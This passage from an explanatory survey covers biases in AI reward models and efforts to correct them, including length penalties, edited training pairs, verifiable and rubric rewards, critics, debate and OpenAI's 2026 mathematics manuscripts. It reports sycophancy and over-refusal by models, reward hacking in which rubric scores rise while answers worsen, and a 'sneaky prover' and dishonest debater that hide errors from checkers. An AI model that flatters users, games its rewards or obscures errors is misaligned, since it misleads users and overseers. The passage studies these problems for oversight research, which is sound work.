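Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and a GPT-4o version from November 2024, five months before the withdrawn update. On the advice requests, GPT-5 clearly approved of the user twice as often as GPT-4o did, and disapproved only slightly more often. On the statements about harmful acts, GPT-5 clearly approved in about 4 per cent of all its answers, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-5 seems less likely than GPT-4o to endorse harm, but just as likely to side with users in everyday matters.

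The high rate for the November version also means that the withdrawn update cannot have created the tendency. OpenAI went back to what it called more balanced responses, but this meant they were more balanced than the faulty update's. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to the models people use in late 2026.

### Tracing a habit to a training stage

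Outsiders rarely know which training stage caused a released model's behaviour, because they normally see only the finished model. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusual in describing changes to training, but the update combined several changes, so their effects are hard to separate.

Inferring a model's behaviour from preference data can mislead, as a study of a much smaller habit shows. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) investigated why the phrase "rather than" became about seven times as common in papers on natural language processing between 2019 and 2026. They report that raters in four public collections of comparisons, two with human raters and two with AI judges, favour answers that contain the phrase, as do public reward models. From this evidence alone, one would conclude that preference training had spread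 the phrase.

The researchers checked this with Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. They had each copy write 100 papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The finished model used the phrase no more often than the copy trained only to imitate examples, even though the preference data used to train Tülu 3 was one of the four collections. Two recent commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, used the phrase in every paper they wrote.

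Zamaraeva and colleagues still suspect preference training, and suggest that the cause lies in commercial developers' private data and objectives. They may be right, since Tülu 3 8B is a small model that wrote much shorter papers than the researchers asked for, and it might not show a habit that larger models acquire. Settling the question would require comparing a commercial model from before and after its preference training, and only its developer has both copies.

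## Trials of correcting one surface feature at a time

If a reward model overvalues length, developers can lower its scores for longer answers, and they can treat lists, jargon or agreement in a similar way. These corrections usually reduce the feature they target. Whether they improve the answers is less clear, because most trials measured the feature itself or an AI judge's preference and did not check correctness.

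### Charging for length

The simplest correction lowers the reward by a fixed amount per token. The policy then maximises r(x, y) − α|y|, less the usual KL penalty, where α is the deduction per token and |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point for every 100 tokens of padding. An α of 0.01 cancels that incentive, but it also deducts two points more from a complete 300-token proof than from a 100-token proof with a gap.

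DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract the charge. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore carried it through the derivation. The best policy is now proportional to π_ref multiplied by exp[(r − α|y|)/β]. Rearranging gives the reward of an answer as

β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + α|y|,

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels as before. The Bradley–Terry formula for a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B therefore gains the term α(|A| − |B|), which attributes part of a longer answer's win to its length.

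With α at 0.01 and a difference of 100 tokens, the formula gives the longer answer a 73 per cent chance of winning at the start of preference training. The update is therefore small if the longer answer won, and 2.7 times as large if the shorter one did.

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF dialogues and rated summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 80 tokens versus 76 in the dialogues and 38 versus 35 in the summaries, but ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long on average. Adding a length penalty brought their length back close to the starting model's.

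The researchers got their strongest result by comparing policies whose answers had the same average length. One group used the length penalty and a small β, and the other used no penalty and a β of 0.5. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the preferred answers in the data. The first group's win rates were close to 20 per cent higher on dialogue and 15 per cent higher on summaries. The length penalty thus let the researchers optimise harder without making answers longer.

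The groups differed in β as well as in the length penalty, so the gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Lamparth and colleagues compared the published results at β = 0.05 and estimate that the penalty cut the win rate on summaries from about 56 to 45 per cent. Park and colleagues describe this drop as not statistically significant, but with 256 answers per policy it is about two and a half standard errors. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, which could account for some of the drop. Each setting also had only one training run.

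*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another change to DPO, which shortened answers by 10 to 40 per cent and improved performance, especially in reasoning. In *Loose Lips Sink Ships* (2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained a small extra model to absorb the effect of length while the reward model learned, then discarded it before reinforcement learning. Human raters preferred the resulting policy to an ordinarily trained one about 57 per cent of the time, according to Lamparth and colleagues' survey, and its answers were shorter.

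### Correcting the measurement

AlpacaEval's AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, and developers could raise their model's score just by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced a correction that, like Arena's style control, changes the measurement rather than the model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. Setting the length difference to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, if a model wins 60 per cent of comparisons and extra length contributes 0.3 to its log-odds, the corrected win rate is 53 per cent.

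Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena's voters also favour longer answers, so the improvement suggests that AlpacaEval's AI judge had favoured them even more. Neither ranking measures correctness directly, so the improvement provides little evidence about it.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression can also go wrong if a model never gives both short and long answers, because the data then cannot show how length affects its win rate. The correction does not remove every effect of length either. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model's corrected win rate varied between 23 and 29 per cent when it was told to write at different lengths. Many trials of training methods rely on this corrected score.

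### Training on edited pairs

Counting tokens does not help reduce jargon or vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead tried to remove the preferences they had found by retraining their four reward models.

They took comparisons from the Skywork data in which neither answer showed a given feature, such as unnecessary jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The original preferred answer remained the preferred one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature. For jargon and lists, they also added 250 ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too artificial.

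Average miscalibration, or disagreement with the human majority, fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent. The average gap in skew between reward models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results for each feature, in percentage points with 95 per cent intervals, were:

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
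|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| List structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to +0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to +6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |

Only the reductions in miscalibration for vagueness and jargon are too large to attribute to chance. For lists and sycophancy, miscalibration may have risen slightly. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection because the reward models had not originally overvalued either feature.

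The method can overcorrect. The added feature always appears in the losing answer, which had already lost before the edit. A reward model can therefore learn that jargon is bad, rather than the intended lesson that it makes no difference. A policy trained on such a reward might avoid a technical term even where a specialist would want it. The researchers did not train a policy, so the study does not show whether this would happen.

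After reward models were trained on 1,500 edited pairs covering length, jargon and vagueness together, their preference for jargon fell from 47.5 to about 23 per cent, close to people's. Their preference for length fell from 60.1 to 45.2 per cent, still well above people's.

### Subtracting an estimate of agreement

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates a property of a text from a network's internal activations. Their probe computed a sycophancy score S from a reward model's activations. They weighted this score by λ and subtracted it from the reward R to give R − λS, setting λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward.

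In the test Lamparth and colleagues describe, the model OpenChat-3.5 gave feedback on 300 poems, a reward model selected the highest-scoring of up to 32 attempts, and GPT-4 judged how sycophantic the selected feedback was. When UltraRM was the reward model, sycophancy rose with the number of attempts, but with the penalty it fell as attempts increased. A second reward model, Starling-RM, already reduced sycophancy without the penalty, and adding the penalty reduced it further.

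Papadatos and Freedman did not measure the quality of the feedback. A reward that favoured harsh remarks about good poems could have produced the same result.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues examined what else changes when a length penalty succeeds in shortening answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The reward was a Skywork model's score minus 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They ran each version four times with different random seeds.

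Afterwards, the policies answered open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated how likely each answer was to be right. They also took the multiple-choice test MMLU and a sycophancy test in which the user challenges the first answer.

| | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
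| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers that became wrong after a challenge | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

At the strongest penalty, the policies were less accurate and slightly more confident. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. MMLU scores and sycophancy did not change significantly, although the starting model was already so sycophantic that there was limited room for an increase.

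In the runs without the penalty, accuracy and confidence held steady over 600 training steps. This is evidence against the view that preference training always harms accuracy, although 600 steps is a short run.

Lamparth and colleagues call the length penalty's effect "reward bias substitution" because they think the pressure that had favoured length moved to confidence. *One Bias After Another* found that reward models tend to mark down correct answers that express doubt. Expressing doubt also takes words, so a length penalty discourages it further. But dropping "I'm not sure" from an answer does not make the answer wrong, so these pressures explain the rise in confidence better than they explain the much larger fall in accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues also did not directly test whether the reward for confidence had become more influential, or check whether the penalised policies refused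 more questions.

The penalty was also crude, and there was little excess length for it to remove. Training without it lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped answers at 256 tokens. The 4-point penalty brought answers back to about their original length, with a small drop in accuracy that could be due to chance. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length, and even then the 95 per cent interval for accuracy was wide, from 29 to 52 per cent. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how often it does.

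Lamparth and colleagues cite one similar case, in which Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a length penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4's preference for the penalised policies still declined late in training, and the policies became overcautious and refused too many requests. Miao and colleagues gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often policies refused with and without the penalty.

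A length penalty could also encourage agreement, because telling people they were right takes fewer words than explaining what they did wrong. Lamparth and colleagues reanalysed 14,375 answers from Cheng and colleagues' test, which used Reddit posts whose writers the community had blamed. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. In the training experiment, however, the length penalty had no clear effect on agreement.

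### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle the matter

Researchers often check a correction by scoring the same set of answers before and after applying it. They might confirm that the reward no longer depends on length and that the reward model picks the better answer as often as before. Such a check can miss the substitution of another surface feature for length, because a policy learns from the answers it writes itself, which may differ from those in the set.

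Suppose a reward model adds 0.4 points for each standard deviation of length and the same for confidence. If these features are normally distributed, training with a KL penalty raises each one by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. If length and confidence are uncorrelated in the starting model, confidence rises by 0.4/β. If hedged answers tend to be longer, giving length and confidence a correlation of −0.3, the reward for length reduces the rise in confidence to (0.4 − 0.12)/β, or 0.28/β.

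With the reward for length removed, confidence rises by 0.4/β in both models. The correction does not change the rise in the first model, but makes it 43 per cent larger in the second. A test on a fixed collection of answers would give the same result for both models, because the reward model, the correction and the test answers are the same.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result. They construct four starting models for which every such test gives identical results, although the same correction leads to a different outcome in each:

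- quality improves and no other bias changes
- quality improves but another bias changes too
- another bias changes and quality does not improve
- quality falls although no other bias changes

The test lacks information about how the features vary together in the starting model's own answers. Knowing the true quality of every test answer would not supply it, and neither would adding more answers of the same kind.

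Researchers can optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, or use each reward for best-of-N selection, and then compare the two sets of answers for true quality and for the other surface features. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this separates the four outcomes, provided the measurements include every bias that matters. They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with at least two starting models. They also recommend reporting how widely the scores vary, because a correction that halved every score would leave the rankings unchanged but have the same effect as doubling β.

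True quality is hard to measure. TriviaQA has an answer key, so the drop from 56 to 41 per cent was easy to see. On frontier questions, the same drop could go unnoticed while the answers became shorter and more confident.

### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues applied two published length corrections to five reward models. They used each reward model to select the best of 64 answers that a small Llama model gave to each prompt. The prompts were general instructions from AlpacaEval and school maths problems from GSM8K.

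A correction by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the reward. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, with several reward models now preferring shorter answers. This may be because prompts that call for long answers also tend to get higher scores. The curve would then include that difference in the effect of length, and subtracting it would penalise the longer of two answers to the same prompt too heavily.

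The correction had small and mixed effects on quality. Answers chosen with the corrected reward had length-controlled win rates between 48 and 52 per cent against answers chosen with the uncorrected reward. The win rate was significantly below 50 per cent for two reward models and significantly above it for two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent for one reward model and changed by less than a percentage point for the other four.

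The second correction, from *One Bias After Another*, removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's activations. Researchers found the direction by comparing long and short answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval, the correction weakened the link between score and length for all five reward models. It raised the win rate for four of them, to between 51.5 and 54.4 per cent, and lowered it for the fifth, to 46.2 per cent. *One Bias After Another* shares three authors with the re-test, which ran the rival correction at a standard strength without tuning it for each reward model.

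Huang and colleagues' own results were better. When they chose DPO training pairs using their corrected rewards, the length-controlled win rate was about 7 to 9.5 points higher than with uncorrected rewards.

### Thirty papers and a strict standard

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers on correcting such biases. None gave enough evidence to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another. In five, measured quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the re-test. Twelve others reported better answers from the corrected policy but tracked too few other features. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. No paper measured how confident the policy's own answers had become.

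A correction can work even if nobody measured its effect on other surface features. *RRM* (2025) adds training pairs designed to break the link between reward and features unrelated to the prompt. With this method, the length-controlled win rate of a 9-billion-parameter policy rose from 33 to 52 per cent, and its answers became shorter. That gain is too large to dismiss just because nobody measured confidence. However, the win rate comes from an AI judge, and if that judge favours confident answers, the result might not reveal whether the policy's answers became more confident as they got shorter.

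Corrections for length also seem to work better when they preserve useful length. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) balanced the training data so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. The resulting policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning, and it won 25 per cent of comparisons with an ordinarily trained policy and lost 45 per cent. They then let the reward for length vary with the prompt, so that the policy was still rewarded for longer answers to questions that called for detail. That policy won 37 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28 per cent, and its answers averaged 228 tokens, against the ordinary policy's 261.

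## Trials of giving the scorer more to check: tests, rubrics, critics and debate

Correcting for length or jargon does not help a rater who cannot tell whether an answer is right. Developers can also make answers easier to check, which in the toy model gives correctness more weight in the reward. They have tried automatic tests, written rubrics, AI critics and debates between models.

### Rewards that a program can check

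Verifiable rewards use a program in place of a rater. The program checks the final answer to a maths problem against an answer key, or runs unit tests on code. Training rewards any output that passes, so a confident tone does not increase the reward.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) took a model straight from pre-training and rewarded it only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. On a 2024 mathematics competition for strong American school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. However, its reasoning became hard to read and switched between languages. For the version they released, the developers added readable example answers and a reward for keeping to one language.

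An answer key checks only the final answer, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right number earns full marks. Unit tests on code leave out even more. In *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed all of the original developers' tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to be added to the project without changes.

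Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. But all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the central function correctly. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one fit to merge.

In a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four active maintainers from three projects review 296 changes by five models, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' standard than by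 the tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed.

Some rejections were for verbose code or violations of the project's style rules, which matter to maintainers but don't stop the code from working. Other rejected changes did not solve the reported problem or broke something else. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025.

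Unit tests measure whether code works on chosen inputs, not how it reads, so their weakness is nearly the opposite of a hurried rater's. METR suggests that training on automatic scores may make models better at what those scores measure than at the rest of the job. Neither study compared models trained with and without such scores.

### Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A model can also learn to sound sure without any rater preferring confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing never has a lower expected score than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

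They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs three points. An answer that is 90 per cent likely to be right earns 0.6 on average, and one that is 60 per cent likely to be right loses 0.6.

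OpenAI published an example alongside the paper. On a test of short factual questions, its model o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. o4-mini scores slightly higher when only correct answers count, but when each mistake loses a point, it scores −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The two models differ in many other ways, so the figures illustrate the incentive to guess but do not show that it caused the guessing.

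The penalty works only if someone can identify the mistakes. On a frontier question, a grader without an answer key cannot tell a correct guess from a wrong one.

### Rubrics

Many questions have no single answer that a program could match. A rubric divides the judgement into written criteria, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets each one. If criterion k has weight w_k, and s_k is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

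R = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k.

Gunjal and colleagues observe in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that a verifiable reward is a rubric reward whose only criterion is that the answer matches the key.

Suppose a cardiologist writes a rubric for the Wolff-Parkinson-White question. It gives 5 points for warning against verapamil, 3 for naming procainamide, and 2 each for referring the case to a cardiologist, explaining the condition and giving a monitoring plan. The short answer earns 10 of the 14 points, while the long one, which recommends verapamil, earns 4. The judge needs no medical knowledge to mark the answers, because the cardiologist has put the decisive fact into the rubric.

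Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions this way. In the first version of their paper, they report that it scored up to 28 per cent higher on HealthBench, a medical test, than a model trained on a single overall mark from an AI judge. HealthBench also uses rubrics, written by doctors, so it may miss some of the same faults as the training reward.

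Rubrics can also supplement answer keys. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematical reasoning that penalise spurious steps a right-or-wrong reward would miss. It also cites a study in which using verifiable rewards for some questions and rubric rewards for others worked better than using either alone.

The formula is weak because adding material can raise an answer's score but seldom lowers it. Suppose a third answer warns against verapamil, covers everything else in the rubric, and then lists verapamil as an option if procainamide is unavailable. It scores 14 out of 14, because the cardiologist did not think to include a criterion penalising answers that contradict the warning.

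*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found something similar in training. In clinical consultation, coverage of the desired content rose by 5 points while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half of its starting level. The trained policy wrote four times as much as the untrained one. The decline appeared only on criteria the researchers had kept out of training, so a developer who followed the training score would have seen an improvement. The pattern held for two model sizes and every random seed, but not in every subject. Two AI judges preferred the trained policy's answers in dialogue and writing but disagreed about science.

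A rubric reward can fail because the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't, or because the rubric omits something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these causes by using stronger judges, which made fewer marking errors. The trained model still scored higher on the rubric than the model it started from, but judges of the same class preferred the starting model when they compared the answers without the rubric. This reversal is hard to explain by marking errors. Both verdicts come from AI judges, however, so neither establishes which answers were more correct.

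*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures the marking errors as the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. It tries to reduce the problem by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins. Either method might have helped with the verapamil list. On a frontier question, though, the rubric may lack a criterion that no expert knows to write.

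### Preferences that people do not write down

A rubric also leaves out anything that people value but struggle to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much is left out, using 2.8 million texts and 317 million existing human judgements of them, such as upvotes on jokes and decisions to accept software changes. It sets 42 prediction tasks in seven domains: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, creative writing and humour.

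For each task, the researchers built three predictors of people's choices. The first used only checks that a program can run. The second added written criteria, which an AI judge applied. The third, which they call the full model, also learned directly from the texts and the choices, much as a reward model does.

Each predictor's score is how often it ranked a text that people had chosen above one that they had not, so guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on short stories, the written criteria and programs together scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. The criteria and programs therefore achieved 57 per cent of the full model's improvement over guessing (0.165 of 0.292).

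The share that programs and written criteria missed was 34 to 39 per cent in creative writing and peer review, compared with 8 to 26 per cent in mathematics and 8 to 28 per cent in code, two subjects that developers usually regard as checkable. One of the mathematics tasks is to predict which contributions the maintainers of mathlib, a library of machine-checked proofs, will accept. The maintainers may reject a proof as too clumsy even if it passes the computer's check.

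On a mathematics question-and-answer site, programs meant to check correctness scored 0.55 or less at predicting which answer the asker would accept, while written criteria scored 0.65 to 0.66. This doesn't show that people ignore correctness, because a simple program can't follow most informal mathematics, and if nearly all the answers on the site are right, correctness can't explain which one is accepted. One of the strongest written criteria was that every inference should be warranted, which is also a judgement about correctness.

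More criteria, better prompts and stronger judges did not close the gaps. The researchers also tried to remove the influence of irrelevant features, but they don't claim to have proved that what remains is tacit knowledge. Two annotators compared texts that scored high with the full model but not on the criteria with texts whose two scores were closer. They most often mentioned clear writing, a twist and novelty.

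Spangher and colleagues also report that the more a preference model emphasises written criteria, the more of the unwritten preference it loses, while the reverse does not happen. This suggests that the output of a policy trained on rubric rewards could become less clear or original while its score rises.

Whether that would make a technical answer worse depends on what the unwritten preferences are. They may reflect a mathematician's sense that an argument is sound or a reader's liking for a confident voice, and losing them might help if they are mostly the latter. The study measures what people prefer and has no independent record of which texts were correct.

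### Critics

An AI critic points out possible faults but leaves the judgement to the rater. A rater who spot-checks a long proof will usually miss a single gap, but if the critic flags the right step, the rater has to check only that one.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained such a critic at OpenAI. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. Contractors then compared critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained the critic on those comparisons with RLHF.

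On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. The critic also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that had been rated flawless by humans, although most of the tasks in that data did not involve code. This is direct evidence that human raters miss errors in ordinary rating that a cheap tool can find.

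The critic also invented bugs. People working with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. The researchers could make the critic more or less thorough, but when it found more real problems, it also reported more false ones.

False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. Suppose 10 answers in 100 contain an error, and a critic flags 80 per cent of those but also 20 per cent of the sound ones. It will flag 8 faulty answers and 18 sound ones, so fewer than a third of its objections will be right. A programmer can run the code and dismiss an imaginary bug in a minute or two. A contractor with the cardiology question has no such test, and may mark down the correct answer because the objection sounds expert.

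The critic's own training also depended on raters' preferences, so it could learn to write objections that only look insightful. The inserted bugs partly guarded against this, because the researchers knew where each one was. Most of the code was also short, and a bug that arises from the interaction of several distant parts of a large program is harder to insert and to point to.

### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped it would let a judge settle questions the judge couldn't answer alone, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's weakest claim.

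Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time with the debate and 60 per cent without it. For AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the policy argued without an opponent, training for approval made human evaluators less accurate. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that persuasive skill does less harm when an equally skilled opponent argues the other side.

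The judges in Khan and colleagues' study lacked a text, and a genuine quotation could supply the missing part. A rater may also have all the information but be unable to follow the argument. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested AI judges on both kinds of task in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results of that comparison were mixed on mathematics, code and other questions where the debaters had no extra text.

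If a debater can quote a guideline on verapamil, the contractor with the cardiology question can use it to judge the answer, but somebody judging a new proof can't rely on a quotation to settle whether a step is valid.

A dishonest debater may also split a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater then knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the bad step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules to deal with this. One debater breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the other only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. They prove that an honest debater can then win without needing far more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes the conclusion is stable, meaning it does not depend on tiny differences in those estimates. They did not test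 the method on trained models.

### Training answers to be easier to check

Developers can also train the policy to write answers that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy improved, but people with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions as judging those of a less heavily trained model.

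The researchers then trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for solutions that convinced the verifier. These had to be correct when it played the helpful prover and incorrect when it played the sneaky prover. The verifier trained on solutions from both roles, and the process repeated.

Over the rounds, people in a hurry became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no human had rated any during training. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The training made the helpful prover's solutions more legible, but it improved their accuracy only about half as much as training on correctness alone did.

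A developer would release only the helpful prover, and the experiment gives some reason to think its solutions would be easier to check. But the rewards for both parts depended on an answer key. Without one, training cannot reliably tell a clear correct solution from a convincing wrong one, which is what a rater needs help with.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

A computer can check a proof in research mathematics without an answer key or a rater if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The computer verifies that each step follows from the previous ones and from accepted axioms. Most research proofs have no Lean version, and OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness is "hard to establish without expert review".

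On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's late-November article *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each group has one main result, roughly 215 main results have no Lean proof.

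If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement is true given the axioms, regardless of how the manuscript is written. People still have to check that the formal statement means what the theorem's title suggests. Experts make mistakes when they translate theorems into formal statements, as they did with the theorems from the *Annals of Mathematics*. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* reports that a public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections by 2 October.

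Even with the right statement, the Lean proof may differ from the argument in the manuscript. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they told the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation and produced a valid proof, so Lean confirmed a true theorem even though the written argument was wrong.

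Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the written proof and the Lean code for OpenAI's best-known result, announced in September, that the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can break down. One estimate in the manuscript bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different proof in the two versions. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

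A correct proof may also teach its readers little. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes proof was technically correct but struggled to learn anything from it. Lean does not check whether a proof is clear, or whether its result is new or important.

When a manuscript has no Lean proof, somebody has to find the errors by reading it. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It revised 14 others, some of them to repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). These numbers are a minimum, since they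 count only faults found so far.

Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If OpenAI included the model's failed attempts, mathematicians could see how often it had presented a false proof as complete.

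The writing would seldom appeal to a hurried rater. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one mathematician's colleague tried to read the paper on a favourite problem and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". When the same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, its response described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". That objection needs expert checking as much as the manuscript does.

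Independent confirmation has been slow. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examines 38 of the groups for new methods but does not verify several of the most prominent proofs, including those on Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers and a case of the Hodge conjecture. It notes that some manuscripts, like the withdrawn ones, depend on others that nobody has verified. It recommends that somebody outside OpenAI match the Lean files to the stated theorems and rerun the computer check.
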